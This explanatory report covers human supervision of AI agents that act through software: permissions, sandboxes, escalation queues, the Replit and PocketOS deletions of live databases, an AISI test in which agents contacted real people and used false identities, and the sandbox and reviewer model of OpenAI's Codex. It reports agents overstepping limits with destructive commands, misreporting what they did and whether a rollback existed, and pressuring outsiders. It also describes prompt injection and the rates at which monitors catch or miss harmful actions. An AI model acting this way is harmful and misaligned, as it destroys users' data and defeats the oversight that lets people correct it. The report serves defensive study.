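# Human supervision of AI agents that act through software in high-stakes settings

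## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions in software. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent runs the command, edits the file or changes the record itself. Agents now write and deploy code, operate laboratory instruments and handle some prescriptions, usually for an organisation that is responsible for the results. Supervising an agent means setting limits on what it can do, approving or watching its actions, and finding and repairing its mistakes. This is difficult because agents act faster than people read, and one person may have several to watch.

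### How an agent acts

A hospital pharmacist might ask an agent to correct a medication record that lists a blood thinner at 10 mg a day when the doctor prescribed 5 mg. The agent works in a loop. It reads the current state of the system, here the patient's chart, and then requests one action, known as a tool call, such as running a search or editing an order. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and returns the result. The agent reads the result and repeats the cycle until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call this surrounding software the harness. It matters to a supervisor because the model only proposes actions, and the harness determines whether they run.

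*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses a typical set-up. Its agents attempt 300 tasks written by physicians, with nine functions for using the record system and at most eight rounds per task. In each round, the agent can send a read request, send a write request or finish. The pharmacist's correction would fit well within the eight-round limit, since the agent would find the patient, fetch the current orders, check for allergies and submit the new dose.

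In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes an ordinary software process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal. An engineer can inspect a conventional dose-correction script before the hospital installs it, because the script specifies what will happen in each situation. An agent works out its steps as it runs, so testing shows only how it behaved on the test cases, and the hospital still has to deal with whatever sequence of steps it produces on the ward.

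*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) contains an example of such a sequence going wrong. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small, old model, to update a patient's medication dose. It tried to submit the change before reading any of the patient's orders, and got an error. It then found the latest order, overwrote it instead of creating a new one, and reported a new dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, although the request did not state a dose. After further safety training, the same model asked for the missing dose. The overwrite was a well-formed request, so a record system would not reject it because of its format. Current models are far more capable, but the episode shows the kind of mistake a supervisor has to catch.

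### What a supervisor can see and block

Supervision depends heavily on how the agent connects to the software. Many agents use an application programming interface (API), a set of requests with fixed, labelled fields. The agents in *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test built on the health-record standard FHIR, read lab results and create medication orders this way, and each write returns a copy of the record it created. The pharmacist's correction arrives through an API as a request that names the patient, the drug and the dose. A short program can check those fields before the request goes through and block, say, any write to a second patient's chart. An API also makes it easy to separate reading from writing. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives its agent nine tools that only read the health record and three that write to it. A hospital with a similar agent could withhold the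 writing tools and still get useful work from the rest.

An agent that types instructions to the operating system at a command line also leaves a readable log. But one short command can start a script that alters thousands of files, so a supervisor who reads the command may understand less about its effects than they think.

Other agents work a graphical screen as a person would, using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They can therefore use old hospital software that has no API, and a human observer can follow the cursor and stop the agent between clicks. Automated monitoring is harder because the log holds screen positions, and a blocking rule would have to work out from an image that a particular click means "sign the order". *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clicks as easy to interrupt but hard to replay meaningfully. It describes API calls and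 commands as easier to log and replay but often harder to undo safely, and a single one can carry much more authority. A click that confirms a deletion still does as much damage as the equivalent command. Working through a screen also adds a timing risk, because the display may change between the agent's last look and its click.

### When the stakes are high

Four things make a setting high-stakes, and all four apply to the medication record. The harm can be severe, because too much of a blood thinner can kill. It can be irreversible, because a pharmacist can restore the old entry in the chart but cannot take back a dose a nurse has given. It can happen quickly, because an agent with a faulty instruction could alter hundreds of charts before anyone opens one of them. And it falls on patients, who did not choose to rely on the agent.

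That last feature is easy to overlook when the user seems to be the only person involved. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, in GovTech Review, reports that an agent working for one user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

The stakes depend more on what an agent is doing than on the system as a whole. The same agent may read a lab result, which is harmless, and a second later cancel an order. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, tells organisations to classify each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Its overall advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which is stricter than many current deployments. Letting an agent change medication orders is hard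 to reconcile with that advice.

### Permissions, sandboxes, run limits and escalation

A **permission** is a rule, enforced outside the model, that allows an action, forbids it or makes it wait for approval. Outside enforcement matters because the model may misread or ignore a rule in its instructions, such as "never change a dose without asking." Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, ranks the places where a rule can be put, from weakest to strongest: instructions to the model, code in the agent's own control loop, a check inside the tool, and a barrier wholly outside the agent's process. Besanson calls a hard legal requirement that exists only in the instructions "an aspiration" rather than a constraint.

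Permissions work best with **least privilege**, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. For the pharmacist's request, the agent could open only one patient's chart and draft one order, and it could not delete anything. Its access would expire when the job ended.

The effect of such rules depends heavily on how strictly they are written. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, turned a written safety policy for a medical-record agent into rules that a separate program enforces. The rules include an allergy check before any medication order, one patient per session and no repeat of a failed write. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs on harmless tasks, and the rules stopped all 89 runs in which an otherwise unguarded agent had tried to write to the record. The two rules that fired most often required the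 agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The replay measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not how much work the agent could still do. Such a policy protects the chart by requiring someone to take the time to confirm each write. Mondl and colleagues also warn that developers may switch the protection off altogether if the rules are too narrow.

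A **sandbox** is a computing environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It limits the damage the agent can do without anyone having to judge each action. The hospital could let its agent practise on a copy of the record system with no connection to the live pharmacy, where a wrong dose would hurt nobody. But the agent's correction is useless until it reaches the real chart, and the sandbox then has to allow access to it.

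A **run limit** caps an agent's steps, time, spending or use of a resource, and the agent must stop when it reaches the cap. Without one, an agent can loop indefinitely or start further agents that run up their own costs. Run limits are easy to set up and reliable against this kind of runaway behavior, but they do little about a single bad action, such as overwriting a dose with one tool call.

**Escalation** passes a decision from the agent to a person when a stated condition is met. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists the possible triggers: a rule set in advance, the agent's uncertainty, or a pattern, such as mounting cost, that the coordinating software detects. A hospital might escalate every change to a blood thinner and every dose change above a set percentage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action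 needs human approval. That seems right, because an agent that has misunderstood a request may still be confident about it.

### Before, during and after the action

A person can step in at three points. With **prior approval**, a person or another model must accept an action before it runs. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical AI, describes the usual clinical version, in which the agent drafts and queues an order and a clinician reviews and signs it. With **live monitoring**, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. With **later review**, a person checks all or a sample of the agent's actions after they have taken effect. The pharmacist could sign the corrected order, watch the agent enter it, or review the day's changes at five o'clock, but only requiring a signature ensures that the check happens before the next dose.

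The approver can also be a **reviewer model**, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions. Boredom does not affect its reviews, but it makes its own mistakes, and someone still has to decide what happens to the actions it blocks.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that no amount of diligence at these points will be enough. A person who approves every action has little reason to delegate the work, while one who looks only at overall patterns may not see a pattern until the harm is complete. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of a supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the outcome. Since monitoring is the part people do worst over long periods, Baum and colleagues would shift effort from it to writing the agent's rules, values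 and escalation conditions before it starts, and to inspecting the results and revising afterward. This is sensible, but it requires the rule-writer to foresee what the agent will run into, and people use the agent partly because nobody could list the steps in advance.

### How much one person can check

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly human attention runs out. Let *n* be the number of actions an agent takes per hour, *q* the share that goes to a person, and *t* the time each one takes to check. Then

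review time per hour = *n* × *q* × *t*

If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and 5% are escalated, its supervisor gets 50 requests. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 25 minutes. Two such agents require 50 minutes of review every hour, and three require 75, which is more than one supervisor can do. Thirty seconds is also little time for someone who has to open a chart and compare a dose with the doctor's note.

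Delay becomes a problem before the hour is full. Besanson treats escalations as a queue in which requests arrive at random and some take longer than others. With one reviewer, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = (λ ÷ μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests per hour and μ the number the reviewer can handle, here 120. One agent's 50 requests wait about 21 seconds each on average. Two agents' 100 requests wait two and a half minutes, seven times as long for twice the work. Two and a half minutes is harmless if the corrected dose sits in a drafts folder. It is a long time if the new dose is already live and a nurse is at the bedside. Besanson's remedy is to refuse the action whenever nobody answers within the time in which it could still be undone.

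A third formula concerns what slips past. Let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful and *c* the **catch rate**, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops:

harmful actions that get through per hour = *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, of which 2 are harmful. If supervision catches 90% of the harmful actions, one gets through every five hours on average. If it catches 50%, one gets through every hour. Catching a harmful action requires the escalation rules to send it to a reviewer and the reviewer to recognise it. If the rules escalate 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer spots 80% of those, the overall catch rate is 72%.

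At most two of the 50 requests an hour concern anything harmful. The rest are **false alarms**, acceptable actions that a reviewer blocks or escalates. Better rules have a limited effect because there are so many harmless actions. Even a 1% false-alarm rate yields 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

Three hazards make the formulas less stable than they look. **Approval fatigue** is the decline in attention that follows many routine approval requests. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, and researchers have studied it extensively among clinicians. Both lower the catch rate. **Prompt injection** is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. For example, someone could add a line to a scanned referral letter instructing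 the agent to cancel an order. Prompt injection works because the model processes data and instructions in the same way, and it can raise the share of harmful actions without warning.

Fatigue may also make a person who has to check more actions miss more of the harmful ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions, the best setting, let 42% through. The percentages mean little outside the simulation, because no human took part and the result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed. But it is plausible that reviewing fewer actions can stop more of the dangerous ones, which is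 a reason against the common instinct to add another approval step after every accident.

An operator can measure reviewers' workload and how many errors they catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how many approvals each reviewer handles per hour and how long each one takes. When the load passes a set threshold, it recommends slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. It also recommends adding known errors to the queue. A hospital could mix a few requests for wrong doses in with the real ones, keep the planted requests isolated from the live record, and count how many its pharmacists stop on a busy afternoon.

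## Agents that had more access than their task needed

Two coding agents each deleted a company's live database, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both were under written instructions not to act without permission, but the deletions went through because each agent held or found a credential that the receiving system accepted.

### The Replit deletion

Replit's website lets people build an app by describing it in ordinary language, which enthusiasts call vibe coding. Replit's agent writes the code, runs commands and manages the database. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it almost daily. His early posts were cheerful, even after he ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*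 (2025), a copy of a report in The Register, quotes him at that point calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the start of the trouble to 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. By then, the project's instruction file forbade changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change before making it, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The project was also under a "code and action freeze", which meant nothing in the live system should change.

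Then some database queries came back empty, and the agent ran `npm run db:push`. Developers typically use this command to make a database's structure match an app's code, but it can delete whole tables. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the database was gone. The database had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to the agent's messages quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

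When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and rated the severity of its conduct at 95 out of 100. The press quoted these replies widely, but they are weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible account that may not match what produced the action. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.

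The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature, including the rollback of database changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. His mistake was easy to make because the agent that had caused the damage was also his main source of information about it.

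In a post of 20 July that NDTV reproduces, Masad confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and said that this "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The other details come mostly from Lemkin's screenshots, which do not establish why the queries came back empty. It is also unclear what the often-cited eleven warnings in capital letters referred to. SaaStr's account links them to the freeze, while in The Register's report Lemkin mentions them after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had made up. According to heise online, the data were real but the app was a demonstration, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

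### Why an instruction is not a permission

According to SaaStr's account, the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to live data while it was building and testing. At the time, Replit used one database for both an app's preview and its public version, which Lemkin had not realised.

The freeze failed because it existed only as text for the model to read, which is the weakest of Besanson's four places for a rule. When the agent requested the command, the software around the model passed it to the operating system, which used the project's stored connection to the database. The database found the credential valid and ran the command. Nothing along that path had any record of a freeze. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to delete tables, the same command would have returned an error, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

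Instructions influence what an agent attempts, and an agent that usually follows them will cause fewer accidents. But the user cannot predict when the agent will ignore them, and they do not change what its connection allows it to do. On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test, a routine check of one piece of code, without deleting a database.

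### A second deletion, at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It needed a token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting live storage. A single request took nine seconds to delete the production database and the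 backups attached to it.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware then reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full.

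Crane and Railway disagree about part of the cause. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token and says that this one had access to the whole account, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Neither side is neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend. But they agree that the token had far more access than its job required and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately.

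Both agents ran into something unexpected and tried to fix it with a destructive command that nobody had asked for, but they reached the live data in different ways. Replit's platform gave its agent a connection to the data as part of its normal work. PocketOS's agent was working in a separate test environment and reached the live data with a key that somebody had left where the agent could find it.

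### Controls that would have held

Separating test and live systems would have prevented the Replit deletion, and it was the first thing Replit changed. Replit's current documentation says the agent can edit a development database but not the production database. The only remaining route between them is that, when the user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the production database. Replit flags any changes that could remove data, offers to test them on a copy, and waits for the user's approval.

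This puts a person at the right point, but the approval can be hard. For instance, if the agent has renamed a column, the user must confirm the rename, or the system deletes the column's data. Vibe coding attracts people who have never managed a database, and some of them will not understand the question. The separation also covers only the database that Replit manages. If the user connects an app to an outside database, the protection depends on what that connection allows.

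PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the credential the agent used also worked outside it. The agent's task was to work on the staging copy, so under least privilege it needed a token valid only for one project's staging environment, and no access to the file that held the domain token. A sandbox like the one OpenAI's Codex uses can restrict which files an agent reaches.

The domain token also needed its own limits, which are harder to get right. Abdelwahab says Railway's project tokens can be restricted to a single environment. Crane complained that they do not restrict what a token can do there. If that is correct, a token for managing the live site's domains could still have deleted the site's storage, even at the narrowest setting. Preventing this would have required limiting the token's actions as well as where it worked.

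An expiry date would also have helped, because a token that stopped working an hour after someone had set up the domains would have been useless to an agent that found it months later. Railway now points customers to a connection for AI tools that issues short-lived tokens, covers only the projects the user selects and offers a fixed set of actions. An agent can still misuse one of those actions, and the new connection does nothing about old tokens left in files, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

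People avoid narrow credentials because someone has to work out in advance what the job requires, and the agent will stall whenever they have left something out. Broad tokens never cause this delay.

Making access read-only by default prevents some of this damage. Both agents did the damage while investigating a fault, which usually requires only read access. Replit's agent now views live data through a read-only copy that the platform keeps up to date, so it can find out why a query comes back empty without being able to change the data. Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent discusses changes but doesn't make them. SaaStr welcomes this but doubts that it amounts to a real freeze. Read-only access also doesn't protect confidentiality, because an agent that can read 1,206 people's records can still copy them somewhere they should not be.

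Backups protect against an agent only if the agent's credentials do not give access to them. Crane complained that Railway kept its customers' backups in the same volume as the data, so wiping the volume wiped both. Railway also held "disaster backups" at another site, outside the customer's control, and Abdelwahab says it keeps these for every customer. Yet for two days PocketOS did not know whether anything recent had survived. Lemkin was in a similar position for about a day, when he had a working rollback but the agent told him he had none. A company that practises a restore before it gives an agent access to the data does not have to rely on the agent to find out whether the data can be recovered.

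The easiest of these controls to add is delayed deletion. Railway gave people who deleted a volume on its dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion, but it acted immediately on the same request sent through the API. Immediate deletion suited scripts that engineers had written and tested, but the agent used the API too, so its deletions had less protection than a person's. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API requests and also delayed the deletion of backups. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days.

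Delaying deletion only helps if someone notices in time, and a 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, when staff may be away. It also doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites with wrong values, since nothing has been deleted. Crane wants destructive requests to wait for a confirmation that the agent cannot supply, such as a reply through a separate channel like text message. Replit's on-screen confirmation, which makes the user type "restore" before restoring a backup, guards against a careless click, but an agent that can operate the screen could type the word too.

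### An internet connection without limits

None of these repairs helps when an agent's action affects someone outside the organisation. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations on the live internet.

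In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also approached other people directly, and one left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had given the agents access to the whole internet, intending them to use it only to download tools. Its staff had not expected an agent to contact people, and they had neither blocked this nor told the agents to avoid it. AISI had also switched off the model developers' filters against misuse, as it commonly does to measure a model's full capabilities.

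Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. The prompt does not explain all of the actions, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had what they needed. When AISI published the report, it could not say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

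The conduct began on 25 July, but AISI did not detect it until 28 July, when a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. Live monitoring of the test itself might have caught the first action, but nobody had set it up. Until the alarm, the outcome depended on outsiders who had not agreed to take part, including a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance.

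Least privilege would have required different controls here than in the database cases. AISI could have loaded the tools in advance, or sent all traffic through a filter that allowed downloads but blocked logins, uploads and messages. A list of approved websites would not have been enough, because the agent approached the project on GitHub, which is also one of the main places to download tools. AISI is now building finer network controls for these tests, like those it already had for its other tests, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. These restrictions make the tests somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker would have access to the whole internet.

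An agent can also have more access than its instructions state. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told during testing that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models. It says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Permissions that were narrow enough for one model may be too broad for a more capable one, even if the settings have not changed, so an organisation that upgrades the model has reason to review its access as well.

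## OpenAI's Codex: a sandbox with a reviewer at its boundary

The agents at Replit and PocketOS destroyed live data because nothing outside the model stopped them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with tighter limits. It often works on a developer's own laptop, where a program can normally do whatever its user can, including reading saved passwords and deleting files. OpenAI therefore runs Codex's commands inside a sandbox and requires the agent to ask for permission before acting outside it. Since April 2026, a second AI model can answer those requests instead of the developer.

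### Where Codex can read, write and connect

OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, describes three modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit one or run a command. In workspace-write mode, the default for local work, it can also edit files in the project and run routine commands there. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the sandbox.

The workspace is the folder Codex is working in, plus temporary folders. A developer can add other folders, known as writable roots, so an agent working on two related projects does not need access to the whole machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists some places inside the workspace that stay read-only. They are `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, and `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold settings and other material for agents. This prevents an agent that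 destroys the current files from also destroying the saved versions, as the agent at PocketOS did. It also prevents the agent from changing its own settings in those folders. Saving a new version with Git needs approval, because it writes to `.git`. If a folder has no version control, Codex recommends read-only mode.

The limits on reading are much looser. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex can, in its default mode, read files almost anywhere on the computer. It could therefore also read a stray token like the one at PocketOS. But Codex starts with network access off, so it could not use the token on a remote service or send it to anyone without approval.

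The filter that limits Codex to listed sites is off by default, so a developer who turns on network access but forgets the filter gives the agent the whole internet, much as AISI did. Web search works separately. It normally uses an index of pages that OpenAI has already collected, which makes Codex less likely to read a live page containing a prompt injection. OpenAI still advises users to distrust the results. The project's own files can also contain planted instructions, and network settings don't protect against those.

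The cloud version of Codex runs in isolated containers on OpenAI's machines and works in two phases, setup and agent. During setup, it installs the software the project needs and can use the internet and any secrets (passwords and keys) the developer has supplied. The system removes the secrets before the agent phase starts, and the agent works offline by default. This is a strong form of least privilege, because a prompt injection cannot make the agent leak a key that has been removed. However, the agent also cannot test its code against a service that requires the key. When Codex runs on a laptop, keys saved in ordinary files remain on the machine while the agent works.

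### What the operating system enforces

On macOS and Linux, Codex uses the operating system's isolation features. Each command starts with reduced rights, and every program it launches inherits them, so a script cannot escape the sandbox by starting another script. This keeps a script's changes inside the workspace even if nobody has worked out what the script does.

Windows had no suitable feature, so the team built a substitute. Its first prototype blocked the network by changing the settings that many programs check before they connect, so that their traffic went to a dead address. This would stop Git and the usual package installers, but a program with its own networking code could ignore the settings, and Wiesen calls the block "only advisory". Lemkin's code freeze had the same weakness, because it also relied on the agent to comply. To enforce the block, the team gave up its goal of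 a sandbox that worked without administrator rights. Codex on Windows now runs offline commands under a separate user account, and the Windows firewall blocks that account's outgoing traffic.

Within these limits, the operating system cannot check whether Codex's actions match what the developer wanted. It will let Codex delete the wrong file in the project, weaken a test so that faulty code passes, or finish early and report success. Preventing such failures depends on the model's training and on whoever checks the work. Bolin (2026), in *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Inside the Codex sandbox), describes training and alignment as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, with the sandbox as an added layer. Full-access mode removes the sandbox, leaving the model's training to follow policy as the main safeguard.

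Apps that a developer connects to Codex fall somewhere in between. Codex always asks before an action that the app has labelled destructive, but this rule doesn't cover destructive actions that the app's maker has left unlabelled.

### One request under each approval policy

Suppose the agent at PocketOS had been Codex, running on a laptop with the default sandbox. It finds the token in an unrelated file and prepares a command to delete the storage volume on Railway. The next step depends on the approval policy, which is set separately from the sandbox mode.

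Under the usual policy, `on-request`, Codex works without asking until it needs to leave the sandbox. The deletion needs the network, so Codex stops and shows the developer the command. The developer can refuse, approve it once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command not on a list of safe ones, so the developer sees this request along with many harmless ones.

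Under `never`, Codex does not ask for approval. If the sandbox is on, the command fails because it has no connection, and the agent has to do what it can without it. If the sandbox is off, a combination OpenAI calls full access, the command runs and deletes the volume. The `never` setting can therefore be very safe or very dangerous, depending on whether the sandbox is on.

A careful developer would refuse the deletion, but the request arrives among many others, most of them for mundane things such as fetching a web page. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that some users cope with the interruptions by switching to full access, some approve commands they do not understand, and others write standing rules that allow too much. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command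 beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost any Python code outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox. These users worked at a company that builds such agents, so lack of expertise probably doesn't explain much of this behavior.

### Handing the request to another model

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a reviewer model instead of the developer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a classifier for a similar purpose. OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent, which in April ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Its only job is to decide whether a proposed action should cross the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for keeping this job separate: training the main agent to complete tasks creates pressure for it to treat an approval request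 as one more obstacle.

For the PocketOS deletion, the reviewer would receive the exact command and a compact transcript. The transcript would include the developer's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can make read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does. It then weighs the risk of the action against how clearly the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy forbids critical-risk actions outright.

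The reviewer should refuse the deletion. The policy covers both searching for credentials and irreversible destruction, and the transcript would show that nobody had asked to delete a volume. The decision would be harder if the developer had typed "clear out the old staging storage". The command would then look authorised, and it might not show that the volume also holds live data and backups. The reviewer would have to look that up, and it might not be able to do so with a read-only check and no login to Railway. A human approver would face the same difficulty, but might remember how the company had set up its storage.

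After a refusal, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. It may continue with a materially safer alternative, or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the current turn (the work that follows one user message) after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Without the second limit, an agent could avoid the first by making a harmless request after every two refusals. An agent can still continue after nine refusals in 50 reviews, provided no three are consecutive.

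If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action does not run. Besanson recommends the same when no human reviewer answers in time. The developer can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users authorise that kind of action.

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, who could also have approved them. Turning it on does not add a writable folder, open the network or unlock a protected path. Under `never`, Codex makes no approval requests, so Auto-review has nothing to review. When Codex operates desktop apps through the screen, its requests to use an app still go to the user.

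That description is accurate, and useful to an administrator who wants to know whether Auto-review loosens the sandbox. But Trębacz and colleagues also write that Auto-review "expands what Codex can do without human intervention". The same actions can run as before, but when a developer turns it on, most of those that cross the sandbox boundary do so without a person having seen them.

### Ten thousand actions

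Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without approval. The other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, Codex continues by a safer route. In the other three cases, it stops and the matter goes to the user.

Auto-review cuts the number of requests a developer must approve by hand from 720 to three. That is a 240-fold reduction, in line with OpenAI's broader estimate of roughly 200. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and 7.2% of them need approval, a developer without Auto-review gets 72 requests an hour and spends 36 minutes checking them at 30 seconds each. With Auto-review, a request reaches the developer about once every three hours and 20 minutes. One person would then have time to supervise dozens of agents, but would know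 very little about what any of them was doing when a request came in.

Most of the reduction in human approval requests comes from the sandbox rather than the reviewer. If Codex had no sandbox and a person approved each action, there would be 10,000 requests. The sandbox removes 9,280 of them without a person or model having to judge an action, and the reviewer handles nearly all of the remaining 720.

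OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the task and the settings. They can evidently be much worse. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer reported that reviews accounted for far more of the month's 12,092 turns than did the models the customer had chosen. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a project whose ordinary work repeatedly needs access outside the boundary. Each review is an extra model call, which can add to the customer's usage. OpenAI advises changing the boundary to allow a particular folder, or a precise command such as the one that runs the project's tests, instead of having the reviewer approve the same thing repeatedly.

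Someone would have to judge each of the seven denials to know whether it prevented an accident. The reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests in the snapshot, or about 1%. On real internal traffic from March 2026, it approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved, so it refused about 0.9%. At that rate, most or all of the seven could be false alarms. They could also be requests that a tired user would have wrongly approved.

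### The April 2026 tests

Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI could not use it to measure how many the reviewer stops. It tested the reviewer largely on synthetic cases instead.

| What OpenAI measured | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | Real internal traffic | 99.1% |
| Overeager actions caught | Synthetic | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections caught, in three attack categories | Synthetic | 99.3% |
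| Prompt injections caught, in all categories | Synthetic | 90.2% |
| Runs in MonitoringBench (Hard) with at least one action refused | Benchmark | 96.1% |

In an overeager action, the agent goes too far in pursuing the user's goal, by sending data where it should not go, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Both database deletions were overeager actions, so 90.3% is the most relevant catch rate for them. The reviewer misses about one such action in ten. The catch rate for prompt injection is probably higher because a planted instruction tends to conflict with the user's request, while an overeager action resembles a step toward fulfilling it.

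The 99.3% figure covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data to an outside site. When Trębacz and colleagues included the other categories, among them destructive deletion and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, and if so, the labels were more at fault than the reviewer. Still, the higher figure is a poor guide for anyone whose main worry is a deleted database.

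MonitoringBench uses a more generous measure, which counts a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, even one that came after the harmful action.

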